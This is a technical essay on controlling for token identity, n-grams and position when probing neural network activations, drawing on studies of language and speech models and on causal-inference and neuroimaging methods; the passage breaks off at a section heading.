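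For activation b, the same method attributes everything to the token and leaves an R² of 0. The method therefore preserves a feature that varies with the passage, but does not count what the network has encoded about individual words. It also assumes that the label comes before the inputs. This assumption is natural when the label is the topic a writer had in mind, but less so when an annotator derived the label from the finished text.

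### Three questions that need different controls

Whether 0 is the right answer for activation b depends on what the researcher wants to know. Researchers often use residualization to answer three different questions, which are easy to confuse because answering each one begins with a probe.

| Question | Suitable comparison | Should we subtract token means? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activation predict the property beyond the token? | Predictions from the token, with and without the activation | Yes, if we also account for the token in the label |
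| Did training produce a representation of the property? | The trained network against an untrained one | No, because training may have shaped the means |
| Does the model use the representation? | The model's output before and after a change to the representation | No, because the model may use the means |

If the question is whether an activation predicts anything beyond what the token already predicts, token identity is a legitimate control whatever the causal diagram looks like. We can learn nothing about the passage from activation b that we couldn't work out from the word, so a result of 0 is correct.

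When the question is about learning, the cause of interest is training. Training leaves the text unchanged but affects B̂, and therefore the fitted values TB̂ that residualization subtracts. Each fitted value is the network's average response to a token, which lies on the path from training to the activation. Subtracting each network's own token means from its activations therefore removes some of the difference that training made between a trained network and an untrained one.

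If training gave activation b its values of 0.9 on "loan" and 0.1 on "river", then the network has learned which words relate to finance. The residualized score of 0 correctly shows that activation b predicts nothing beyond what the token predicts, but it doesn't show that the network learned nothing about finance.

A high raw score doesn't prove that the network learned anything either, since probes can succeed on untrained networks. One remedy is to train the probe on some words and test it on others, in both the trained and the untrained network. Random weights wouldn't place "mortgage" closer to "loan" than to "river", except perhaps by chance or through shared pieces of spelling. A trained network that places them this way has learned something about the words, even if "mortgage" has the same activation in every passage.

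To find out whether the model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe measures only whether a concept is decodable, not how the output changes when someone alters the concept. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction with subject–verb agreement. In a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet", a probe may decode that "cabinet" is singular, but the verb should agree with "keys".

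Removing token means before an intervention experiment can hide the model's use of an activation. Suppose a later layer reads activation b and makes "interest" more likely as the next word when b is high. The residual of b is pure noise, so an experiment that intervened only on the residual would miss this effect. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. A probe on residuals can't provide that bound, because the model still has access to the part we subtracted.

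Researchers who study how a network uses information still need controls, but they should apply them to the intervention. If we push an activation toward finance, we may also make it more like the activation for the token "loan" in ways unrelated to finance. We could compare the result with that of an edit that changes those other properties by a similar amount. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) warns that such work often assumes, without stating it, that the relevant representation is concentrated in single neurons or small subspaces.

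### Is the causal vocabulary necessary?

One can object that a probe is a predictive tool, so calling its controls confounders or mediators makes no sense. In the three-token example, adding activation a to the token raises R² by 0.21, whether the topic caused the words or an annotator inferred the topic from them. A researcher doesn't need a causal diagram to report this gain as a measure of prediction beyond the token.

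I would count that objection as correct for the gain itself, but papers seldom stop there.

Researchers usually conclude that a network does or does not represent something, or that a probe's success was "merely lexical". These are causal claims about what training produced, so they need controls suited to causal inference, even if every number behind them comes from a predictive model.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. Some of these claims described probing results with verbs that suggest a causal role. The count is rough because they had to assign causal meanings to verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use only by convention, so they call the mismatches "potential".

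Prediction also raises causal questions when a researcher expects a result to hold on other text. Chaibub Neto notes that how people collect a dataset can by itself create an association between a confounder and a label. If someone builds a finance corpus by searching for "loan", the word will predict the label better there than elsewhere. A probe that relies on the word will do worse on a corpus built differently.

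### Flexible regression does not choose the controls

A researcher might hope to avoid these judgements by using a flexible method to select the statistics that matter from all those available. Economists have tried this with double machine learning, which estimates a treatment's effect on an outcome when there are many possible controls. One version predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the controls and then relates the two residuals, much as in the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Another selects every variable that helps predict either the treatment or the outcome and controls for all of them in an ordinary regression.

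Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2023), in *Double machine learning and automated confounder selection*, simulated the selection version with 1,000 observations, 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1. When the relevant candidates were confounders, the method selected them and the bias was essentially zero. They then replaced the confounders with two kinds of bad control. One was a collider that shared one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome. The other was a mediator that shared a hidden cause with the outcome.

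| Bad controls among the 100 candidates | Bias with colliders | Bias with confounded mediators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.401 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.534 |
| 50 | 0.134 | 0.728 |

A single bad control in 100 biased the estimate by about 5% or 13%. The method selects confounders by their strong correlation with the treatment or the outcome, so it tends to select bad controls that correlate in the same way. With ten colliders, the method did no better than a simpler procedure that selects controls only by how well they predict the outcome.

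Mediators without a hidden cause produced almost no bias, but only because Hünermund and colleagues measured the error against the direct effect. The method no longer estimated the total effect, and its output would not reveal the change to a user. This case is the closest parallel to token identity when a topic acts through word choice.

Hünermund and colleagues also re-analysed the wage gap between men and women in American survey data from 1981 to 2011. Adding marital status and its interactions to the candidate controls made the estimated gap 10.6% larger on average than in an ordinary regression with the original controls. They think marital status is a mediator that shares hidden causes with wages. That is plausible, but the regression can't confirm it.

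For activations, the risk of over-control grows as the regression predicts them better. Once the control set contains more than token identity, a flexible regression can usually predict more of each activation than a linear one, so it also subtracts more. Cross-fitting, which estimates the regression on one part of the data and subtracts its predictions on another, keeps it from fitting noise. But cross-fitting doesn't protect a learned feature that correlates with the controls, because the regression will predict that feature on new text too.

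Hünermund and colleagues conclude that analysts have to justify each control on theoretical grounds, and that a small set of controls may be better than a large one. With the Spanish nouns, for example, word forms predict the activations at least as well as lemmas do, so a method that selects controls by predictive power would favour word forms. But only the lemma is a suitable control for measuring the effect of gender.

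## Which learned features overlap with token identity, n-grams and position?

Token identity overlaps with anything a network has learned about a word that is true in every context, such as its part of speech or the country a city is in. N-grams overlap with names that span several tokens, with memorized text, and with much of the network's prediction of the next token. Position overlaps with counting and with anything that builds up over a text. Residualization subtracts the average of such a feature at each value of the control, whether the network got that average directly from its input or learned it.

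### Token identity

Any property that is fixed for each token has a between-token share of 1, so removing the token means also removes the property, even if the researcher doesn't know about it or intend to remove it. For example, "is a French city" holds for "Lyon" in every context.

Learned knowledge about a token is distinct from the token's identity. A probe can distinguish "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Hamburg" even in an untrained network, but a network generally has to learn an arrangement that places French cities closer to each other than to German ones. Learning this may not require context, since static embeddings also contain some geography. Subtracting each token's mean activation removes both the identity and the arrangement.

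Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured something close to this distinction in 25 language models and six languages. At every layer, they trained one set of probes to predict a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, so "walk" and "walked" count as the same) and another to predict its inflection, such as plural or past tense. They also gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorizing the label for each word. They call the real accuracy minus the accuracy on random labels "selectivity". It measures how much easier the real property is to read than an arbitrary fact about the word.

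| | Lexeme | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, English | 80–100% in early layers, then falling | about 90–100% throughout |
| Linear probe, Turkish | falls from 95% to 25% | about 80–90% |
| Selectivity | near 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

In English, the lexeme became harder to decode with depth in every model family. The decline was steepest in BERT and its relatives, while the larger generative models retained more lexeme information. The near-zero selectivity suggests that lexeme probes mostly rely on word identity alone. Inflection looks much more like a structure shared across words.

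But inflection is largely fixed for a given word form. "Dogs" is plural wherever it occurs, so for words that are single tokens, regressing out a one-hot code for token identity would remove most of what these probes found. Li and Subramani did not run that regression, but they did take the difference between the mean activations of two inflections, such as "-ed" and "-ing" forms, and add it to the activation of a word like "jumped". This usually changed the inflection the probe predicted. Subtracting each token's mean activation first would have made that difference zero, because the two groups consist of different tokens.

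Their results over the course of training are harder to interpret. In two models with public checkpoints, inflection accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoint and barely changed, while selectivity rose quickly over the first few. Most of that rise must therefore have come from the random labels getting harder to predict. Inflection apparently stayed readable while arbitrary facts about individual words faded, which is weaker evidence than seeing the arrangement emerge during training. There are also far more lexemes than inflections, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap between the two tasks. Split words are another complication, because the probes read them from their last piece, and a piece such as "ed" gives away the tense.

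### How much of an activation depends on the word

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, estimated how much of an activation goes with the word alone. They chose word forms that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and averaged the activations of each word in each class. They then split each average M into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

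μ is the overall mean, α(i) is what word i shares across its two classes, and β(c) is what all the words share when they appear in class c. The interaction γ(i, c) is the remainder, which is specific to word i in class c. To keep sampling noise from inflating the interaction, they ran the decomposition on each half of the data and counted only the part that was consistent across both.

The team applied this to six models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters, three from the Pythia family and three trained on a much smaller corpus. They used 78 forms that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. At the last layer, the parts accounted for these shares of the variance in an activation:

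| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word, α | 19–36% | 25–38% |
| Class, β | 1.5–3.1% | 1.1–2.6% |
| Interaction, γ | 3.2–7.6% | 1.9–3.1% |

The remaining 56 to 72% varied with the particular context. The word's share fell with model size in both families, from 22% to 19% for nouns and verbs in Pythia and from 36% to 26% in the other family.

For a word that is equally common in both classes, subtracting the token mean removes only μ and α. The first row is therefore roughly the share of these activations that a token control would remove. It doesn't separate bare identity from knowledge about the word, because α contains both.

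β and γ survive because of how Houghton and colleagues had to choose the words. "Happiness" is never a verb, so its mean activation includes everything that nouns have in common, and subtracting that mean removes all of it. A token control therefore preserves part-of-speech information only in words that vary between classes, and it preserves less in a word that is a noun nine times out of ten than in one that is evenly split.

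The interaction contains a good deal of grammatical information. After each word's own mean and then the direction that generally separates nouns from verbs were removed, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model, where guessing gives 50%. For subject and object, accuracy was 84%. Controlling for token and part of speech as separate, additive terms would leave this information in the residual.

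The interaction γ also seems to come more from the network's processing than from its input. It made up under 1% of the three parts combined at the embedding layer and between 5% and 24% at the last layer. A linear prediction from the preceding word's activation accounted for at most 21% of it. But not all of γ should be read as stored knowledge about particular words. In a companion experiment, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which word and class combined purely additively. Nonlinear networks still developed a small interaction on those languages, detectable in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

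### N-grams

A token control gives "York" a single mean, so the difference between "New York" and "Duke of York" stays in the residual. A bigram control gives each phrase its own column and mean, so it also removes whatever the network represents about New York on average, including that it is a large American city. The network has to combine two tokens and retrieve something it learned about the pair to represent those facts at "York". The bigram control removes the result of that computation along with the identity of the two words.

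Everything said above about single tokens also applies to words that the tokenizer splits, if the n-gram code is long enough to cover all the pieces. Such a code is in effect a one-hot code for the word. Li and Subramani used the last piece of a split word because earlier studies had located word-level meaning there.

Memorized text is an extreme case. After "To be, or not to be, that is the", a well-trained model will predict "question" almost whatever came earlier. The n-gram determines that prediction but doesn't contain it. An untrained network reading the same words has no trace of it, because the continuation is stored in trained weights. Subtracting the n-gram's mean activation would nonetheless remove it. (These three cases are derivations from how one-hot codes work, not published measurements.)

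Ordinary next-token prediction also overlaps with n-grams, since the next word depends heavily on the few before it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, measured how much of an activation is related to the prediction. They trained a six-layer transformer on sequences of six symbols. Each sequence came from one of three Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The model had to infer from the sequence which chain was producing it, and they call this choice of chain the task.

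They then regressed the activations on three groups of predictors: the task, the current token and the model's own output logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next symbol. The marginal R² of a group is what it explains by itself. Its partial R² is the fraction it explains of what the other two leave over:

partial R² = (R² of all three − R² of the other two) / (1 − R² of the other two)

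They use both measures because the predictors overlap. The logits share 36% of their variance with the task and 35% with the token, so the marginal R² of the logits also reflects what those two explain. The task and the token hardly overlap at all, at 3%. Together the three groups explained 92 to 97% of the variance at every layer. The partial R² values changed a great deal with depth:

| Partial R² | Layers 0–1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 (last) |
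|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Task | 0.03–0.05 | about 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Output logits | 0.04–0.05 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Partial R² is easy to overinterpret when the predictors together explain nearly all the variance. By the formula, the task's partial R² of 0.42 at the last layer means that adding the task to the other two groups of predictors explains only another 2 to 6% of the total variance. The logits' partial R² of 0.86 corresponds to another 18 to 49%.

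A good prediction depends on which chain is producing the sequence, so information about the task ends up in the logits. The fall in the task's score from 0.7 to 0.42 therefore doesn't show that the network had discarded the task by the last layer, and Yan and colleagues interpret it the same way. But a researcher who treated the logits as a routine control and looked only at what remained might conclude that the last layer represents the task weakly, even though the model is using the task information there.

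Unlike tokens and n-grams, which are inputs that affect the activation, logits are computed from the activation. Controlling for them removes the directions that the output depends on, whatever those directions encode. This effect is limited in the small model, which has 6 logits and 128 activation coordinates. GPT-2 has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, far more than it has activation coordinates. Unless the output matrix is degenerate, those logits determine the final normalized activation, and regressing them out would leave nothing.

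At the last layer, about half of the variance between combinations of task and token came from an interaction between them. Adding the logits to the regression absorbed essentially all of it, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the interaction was not genuine. That conclusion should be treated with caution, because the correct prediction depends jointly on the chain and the current symbol, so the logits contain the interaction too. The regression shows that the interaction serves prediction, but not that it was absent.

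To control for predictability without the circularity, researchers can compute next-token frequencies from a corpus instead of running the network. These frequencies still overlap with what the network learned, because training pushes its predictions toward them.

### Position

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position t of text c into averages:

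h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

A one-hot position control subtracts pos(t), the average activation at position t minus the overall mean. The vector ctx(c) is the average activation over text c minus the overall mean, and it clusters by topic. When all the texts have the same length, pos(t) averages to zero over each text, so subtracting it leaves ctx(c) unchanged. The control can still remove part of the signal from features that develop within a text.

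In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the position averages formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, that occupied about 9 to 13 dimensions. Song and Zhong measured the curve's relative size by dividing the strength of the strongest direction in the position averages by that of the strongest direction in the activations as a whole. On web text, this ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2 (these are not shares of variance). Controlling for position therefore changes the activations of some models far more than others.

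As with tokens, separating position itself from the network's learned representation of it is helpful. BLOOM's curve persisted when the input was random tokens, so it can't simply summarize the meaning of a text. But its shape depends on training. A small transformer trained on addition problems arranged positions in a jagged pattern instead of the smooth curve found in language models.

#### Linear and one-hot position

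A researcher can control for position with a single linear term, which captures only a steady rise or fall in each activation coordinate, or with a one-hot code, which subtracts a separate mean at every position. The two give very different results when the mean activations follow a curve across positions. Suppose two coordinates trace one full circle over a text, as cos(2πt) and sin(2πt) with t running from 0 to 1. A linear term explains 61% of the variance of the sine and none of the variance of the cosine, so it removes 30% of the total variance, while a one-hot code removes all of it.

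The clearest real example is character counting. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model has to track the length of the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted that number with an R² of 0.985.

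A linear term would not fully remove the count from the activations, even though a linear probe can predict the count from them. When the team averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took 6 dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. The probe needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily. Residualization runs the regression the other way, predicting the activation from the count, and a linear term can only fit a straight line to that curve.

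Individual features show the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found ten sparse features that respond to ranges of the count, one to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to 45 to 65. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also reports hill-shaped features with no simple linear trend. A symmetric hill that peaks halfway through the range has zero correlation with the count. Regressing out a linear term would therefore leave the hill unchanged, while regressing out a one-hot code for the count would remove it entirely.

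The model uses the information that the one-hot code removes here. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for a different one. This changed whether the model broke the line. The subtraction step is residualization. Deleting the whole character-count subspace had a large effect on prediction only where the next token was a line break, which suggests that the model uses the subspace for little else.

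The model also has to learn to count characters. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. Early in training, deleting the character-count subspace has no effect. The subspace becomes important as the curve forms, at about the time the model's predictions become accurate.

An ordinary position control would remove only some of the information about the character count, because it uses the token's place in the whole text, while the character count restarts on every line. The two are closely related on the first line but less so on later lines, since lines contain different numbers of tokens. Controlling for the number of tokens since the last line break would remove much more.

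#### Evidence that builds up

Many features get stronger as a text goes on because the network has more context. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements in the voice of one of three personas and expressed its activation as a weighted combination of three vectors, one for each persona. The correct persona's weight rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128.

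The mix of texts determines how much of this a position control removes. In a simplified case with two personas, one coordinate grows from 0 to 0.95 over a text when the first persona is speaking, and falls from 0 to −0.95 when the second is. If the personas are equally common, the coordinate averages zero at every position, so subtracting the average removes nothing. If the first persona accounts for 80% of the texts, the average rises to 0.57 by the end, and subtracting it leaves 0.38 for the common persona and −1.52 for the rare one. The gap between them is unchanged, but most of the common persona's build-up is gone.

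A coordinate that encodes confidence loses more of its signal when position is regressed out, because it rises over the course of a text whichever persona is speaking. A one-hot position control removes that average rise entirely, so the residual shows only whether the network is more or less certain than usual at that position.

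## What happens as the controls grow from single tokens to long n-grams?

Longer controls remove more of an activation, and a control for the whole text so far removes all of it. In a left-to-right model, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the same prefix always produces the same activation, apart from rounding. If we give every distinct prefix its own column in the regression, the mean for each column is the activation itself, and the residual is zero, whether the network is untrained or very capable.

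Shorter n-grams approach this limit gradually. The fraction of a feature's variance that an n-gram explains can't fall as the n-gram gets longer, because the longer n-gram includes the shorter one. In "the river near the old bank", the network has to use "river" to identify the kind of bank. If each word is one token, a control for the last four tokens leaves that distinction in the residual, and a control for the last five removes it.

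Lengthening the control therefore sorts features by how far back in the text they depend, not by how much the network had to learn to compute them. A bigram control removes the fact that New York is a large city, which the network had to learn. But a trace of the word "loan" from thirty tokens earlier would survive a ten-gram control, even though it only records that the word appeared. An untrained transformer's activations would contain such traces too, because its attention layers also mix earlier tokens into each activation.

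### The activation also determines the text

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, two different texts give different final activations at their last tokens, so the map from texts to activations is injective.

The theorem covers transformers that read from left to right and have a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. Their components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with corners. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

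To prove it, Nikolaou and colleagues take two texts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They construct weights for which the two activations differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random weights have probability zero of making the activations equal. They then show that gradient descent almost never moves the weights into the set where the activations are equal. Since there are only finitely many texts up to the maximum length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

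Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to a small set of values. But in billions of comparisons across six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two texts with the same activation.

They also introduce an algorithm that recovers a text one token at a time by checking which candidate reproduces the activation at each position. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran it on GPT-2 and recovered all 100 of their ten-token prompts exactly. The algorithm uses the activations at every position, and recovering the text efficiently from the last position's activation alone remains an open problem.

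An activation, then, can't add information about anything once we know the whole text. Yet we can in principle recover any property that the text determines from the activation, even when the weights are random. Neither fact is evidence about learning. A probing result is informative only because we restrict the control to part of the text or the probe to simple predictors, so its meaning depends on those restrictions.

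### When the control determines the feature

Causal inference has a similar problem with controls that are too complete. Overlap, also called positivity, requires that every value of the controls occur with every value of the variable under study. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The topic may affect both the tone and the reply, which is a reason to control for the text. However, controlling for the entire text violates overlap because the text determines the tone. Given the full email, the probability that it is polite is either 0 or 1, so a polite email has no rude email with the same text to compare it with.

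As n-grams get longer, a feature tends to vary less among the occurrences of each one. If half the occurrences of "bank" are in passages about finance, a binary finance feature has a variance of 0.25 among them. If only 2% of the occurrences of "the old river bank" are in such passages, the variance among them is about 0.02, so there is very little variation for an activation to track.

Gui and Veitch address this by discarding the part of the text that predicts only the treatment, which in their example is the email's tone. They train a language model to predict the outcome twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and control for those two predictions instead of the text. This works if the predictions don't determine the tone, which researchers can check by using the two predictions to estimate the probability that an email is polite.

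Gui and Veitch did not apply the method to activations. If the topic were the treatment and the activation were the outcome, we would want to control for words that affect the activation for reasons other than the topic. But an activation has hundreds of coordinates, and two predictions per coordinate might well determine the topic again.

### Small samples bring the limit forward

In practice, an n-gram control can remove an entire activation even when the n-gram is much shorter than the text. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion bigrams and 127 trillion trigrams, so most long n-grams in any sample occur only once or a few times. If an n-gram occurs once, its mean activation equals its only activation, and subtracting the mean leaves zero.

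More generally, suppose that the activations for an n-gram vary independently around their true mean with variance σ². When we estimate the mean from n occurrences and subtract it from those same occurrences, each activation has a weight of 1/n in the mean that we subtract from it. The residual then has variance

σ²(1 − 1/n)

Subtracting an n-gram's mean activation keeps half of the variation within that n-gram if it occurs twice, and 90% if it occurs ten times. If the sample has N occurrences of K distinct n-grams, the average fraction kept is 1 − K/N. With 100,000 occurrences of 80,000 distinct n-grams, it is only 20%.

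Cross-fitting avoids this, because an activation has no influence on a mean estimated from other data, but the error in the estimated mean adds to the residual. If the estimate uses n other occurrences, the variance of the residual is

σ²(1 + 1/n)

With n = 1, we subtract one noisy activation from another, so the variance doubles.

The three-token finance example shows what this does to a probe. With exact means, the probe predicted the original finance label from the residual with an R² of 0.21. The same calculation with estimated means gives lower scores:

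| Occurrences behind each mean | Variance kept, same data | Variance kept, cross-fitted | R², same data | R², cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 50% | 150% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 90% | 110% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Very many | 100% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Both methods lower the score for rare n-grams even though the network's encoding of finance is unchanged. (In the cross-fitted case, occurrences of the same n-gram can also share the error in its estimated mean, which gives a flexible probe a new way to recognize the n-gram.)

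Cross-fitting can't estimate coefficients for an n-gram that is missing from the fitting data. A ridge penalty sets those coefficients to zero, so the regression subtracts nothing for that n-gram and the activation keeps all of its token information. For a rare n-gram, the regression can therefore remove the whole activation when we fit it on the same data, but none of it when we cross-fit.

Using the mean for a shorter n-gram when the longer one is missing makes the control stricter for common phrases than for rare ones. A difference in probe scores between common and rare phrases may then come from the control rather than the network.

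### Scores below chance

Regressing out the controls before splitting the data can push a probe's accuracy below chance. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) found this when they predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. Men have larger brains on average, so the researchers regressed brain size out of the scans to see whether other differences could predict gender. Without the correction, accuracy was well above chance. When they fitted the regression on the whole dataset, accuracy fell below chance in every analysis of white matter and in some analyses of grey matter.

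The effect also appeared in random data that contained no signal. When the confound determined the label completely and there were 1,000 input features, the classifier got 0% of the test cases right.

An n-gram with two occurrences shows how this can happen. After we subtract the mean of their activations, the two residuals are exact opposites, r and −r. Suppose both occurrences are in passages about finance, one in the training data and the other in the test data. The probe learns that r indicates finance, so for −r it predicts that the passage is not about finance.

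The same cancellation affects the whole dataset when the controls determine the label. After the regression, the covariance between each input feature and the label is zero over all the data. If a feature happens to have a positive covariance with the label in the training part, it must have a negative one in the test part. The probe learns the positive relationship and applies it to test data where the relationship is negative.

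This arithmetic can also produce an upward bias. If a researcher picks pairs of passages with the same n-gram and opposite labels, the residual r goes with one label and −r with the other. When the train-test split separates a pair, a probe trained on one passage can classify the other correctly even if the activations are noise. Snoek and colleagues did not simulate this case. For an unpenalized one-hot control, keeping all occurrences of an n-gram on the same side of the split prevents both errors.

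Snoek and colleagues recommend fitting the regression only on the training data in each round of cross-validation, then applying it to the test data. In their simulation without signal, this brought accuracy back to chance. On the brain scans, accuracy was lower than without correction but still above chance. Fitting the regression this way removes the bias from the split, but the residual still lacks any real difference between men's and women's brains that correlates with brain size.

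This bias may explain at least one published null result. After regressing out reaction times on the whole dataset, Todd and colleagues could no longer decode from brain activity which of two rules a person was following. Later researchers controlled for reaction time differently and could decode the rule in many brain areas. Snoek and colleagues think the whole-dataset regression could explain the disagreement.

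They also tested balancing, in which a researcher drops cases until the confound no longer correlates with the label. For the grey matter scans, this removed 46% of the participants, yet accuracy often went up. In a simulated example chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier had misclassified 75% of the dropped cases but only 20% of the retained ones, so the balanced sample was easier to classify. Balancing a text corpus by dropping passages could introduce the same upward bias.

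### From phonemes to triphones

Huo and Dunbar tested progressively longer controls on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They recorded an activation for each 20-millisecond frame of speech at the last convolutional layer (an early stage that processes the sound) and at each of 12 transformer layers. They then regressed out a one-hot code for the phoneme, the diphone (the phoneme with its left or right neighbour) or the triphone (the phoneme with both). They used a linear probe on what remained to predict which of 8,217 words the frame belonged to.

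Regressing out phonemes hardly changed the overall pattern. Word accuracy was low in the convolutional layer, rose sharply in the transformer layers and peaked at a little over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Regressing out diphones lowered accuracy slightly more in the early layers.

Controlling for triphones lowered accuracy substantially in most layers. Even in the best layers, accuracy fell considerably for words of three to six phonemes, but it remained well above the 50.3% achieved by always guessing the most common word for each triphone. Because that baseline is already high, the network has little room to improve on the triphone alone.

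Huo and Dunbar conclude that the later layers encode words partly independently of short phoneme sequences. That seems right, but extending the control to longer sequences couldn't establish that the network represents words apart from their sound. A probe might still identify a five-phoneme word after a triphone control because the network encodes the full five-phoneme sequence. If we regress out that sequence, we also regress out the word, because the sequence almost always determines it. Huo and Dunbar acknowledge that a network could combine enough context for a probe to identify a word without representing words as such.

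The regressions stopped at triphones because longer sequences would have made them unreliable. The number of frames can make this problem look smaller than it is. An average phoneme lasts about 65 milliseconds, so a triphone spoken once provides about three frames, which are probably very similar. The formula 1 − 1/n, which gives the expected share of variance left after subtracting the mean of n occurrences, assumes that the occurrences are independent. For three frames it predicts that two thirds of the variance will remain, but if their activations are nearly identical, almost none will.

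#### Checking the subtraction

Huo and Dunbar ran their check for leftover phonemes both with and without first standardizing the activations, which means rescaling each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. These are the phoneme probe's accuracies in selected layers:

| | Convolutional | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, before subtraction | 46% | 70% | 84% | 87% | 87% |
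| HuBERT, residual | 78% | 48% | 29% | 27% | 36% |
| HuBERT, residual without standardizing | 100% | 97% | 71% | 55% | 82% |
| wav2vec 2.0, before subtraction | 51% | 72% | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| wav2vec 2.0, residual | 35% | 32% | 26% | 29% | 51% |
| wav2vec 2.0, residual without standardizing | 100% | 89% | 57% | 77% | 99% |

Without standardization, a probe could often still predict the phoneme after the subtraction. Huo and Dunbar suspect this is because the activations for different phonemes have differently shaped distributions, which the probe can use. Even with standardization, the phoneme was easier to predict after the subtraction than before in HuBERT's convolutional layer. This is an example of leakage, in which the correction itself adds information about the controls to the residual.

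The control also worked poorly in the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, where phoneme accuracy was 60% and 51%, so the word scores there are weak evidence of anything beyond phonemes. This doesn't affect the main result, because word accuracy peaked in layers where phoneme accuracy was 27 or 28%.

#### Protecting whole words

As we saw earlier, leaving whole-word frames out of the regression protected short words but left more phoneme information in the residual.

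Simple algebra shows why Huo and Dunbar couldn't avoid this trade. The word "I" consists of a single vowel phoneme, which also occurs in words like "time". Let s be the share of this vowel's frames that come from the word "I". Let d be the mean activation in those frames minus the vowel's mean activation in all other words. Without a penalty, the subtraction leaves these averages:

| | Average residual in the word "I" | Average residual for the vowel overall |
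|---|---|---|
| Fit the regression with "I" | (1 − s)d | 0 |
| Fit the regression without "I" | d | sd |

If we include the word, the vowel's average residual is zero, as linear guardedness requires, but the word loses a fraction s of d, the vector that distinguishes it. If we exclude the word, it keeps all of d, but the vowel's average residual is then sd, which a linear probe can use to identify the vowel. Because d carries information about both the word and the vowel, we can't keep all of it for the word without also keeping information about the vowel.

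The trade-off is most extreme when a triphone occurs only as a complete word, which makes s equal to 1. Including the word in the regression data removes its average completely. Excluding it leaves no data for that triphone, so the regression subtracts nothing and all the triphone information remains.

#### When a longer control does harm

A second experiment shows that a short control can help a task that a longer one hurts. Huo and Dunbar used layer 9 of HuBERT to find words in continuous speech without labels, by detecting boundaries and then clustering the segments into word types. They scored the clusters by edit distance, which measures how different the phonemes are between segments in the same cluster, and the boundaries by an F1 score for correctly delimited words. With settings taken from earlier work, they got these results:

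| Regressed out | Edit distance (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 | 0.162 |
| Phoneme | 0.463 | 0.169 |
| Left diphone | 0.490 | 0.162 |
| Right diphone | 0.474 | 0.160 |
| Triphone | 0.556 | 0.136 |

Regressing out phonemes improved both scores, probably because it removed variation that made instances of the same word look different. Regressing out triphones made both scores worse than no correction. The paper's two other settings gave the same result for phonemes and triphones.

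Huo and Dunbar point out that some phonemes rarely follow each other within a word, so phoneme sequences help locate word boundaries. The triphone control may have hurt performance on the task by removing this cue, whether or not it also removed the network's representation of words.

### Controlling for many words separately

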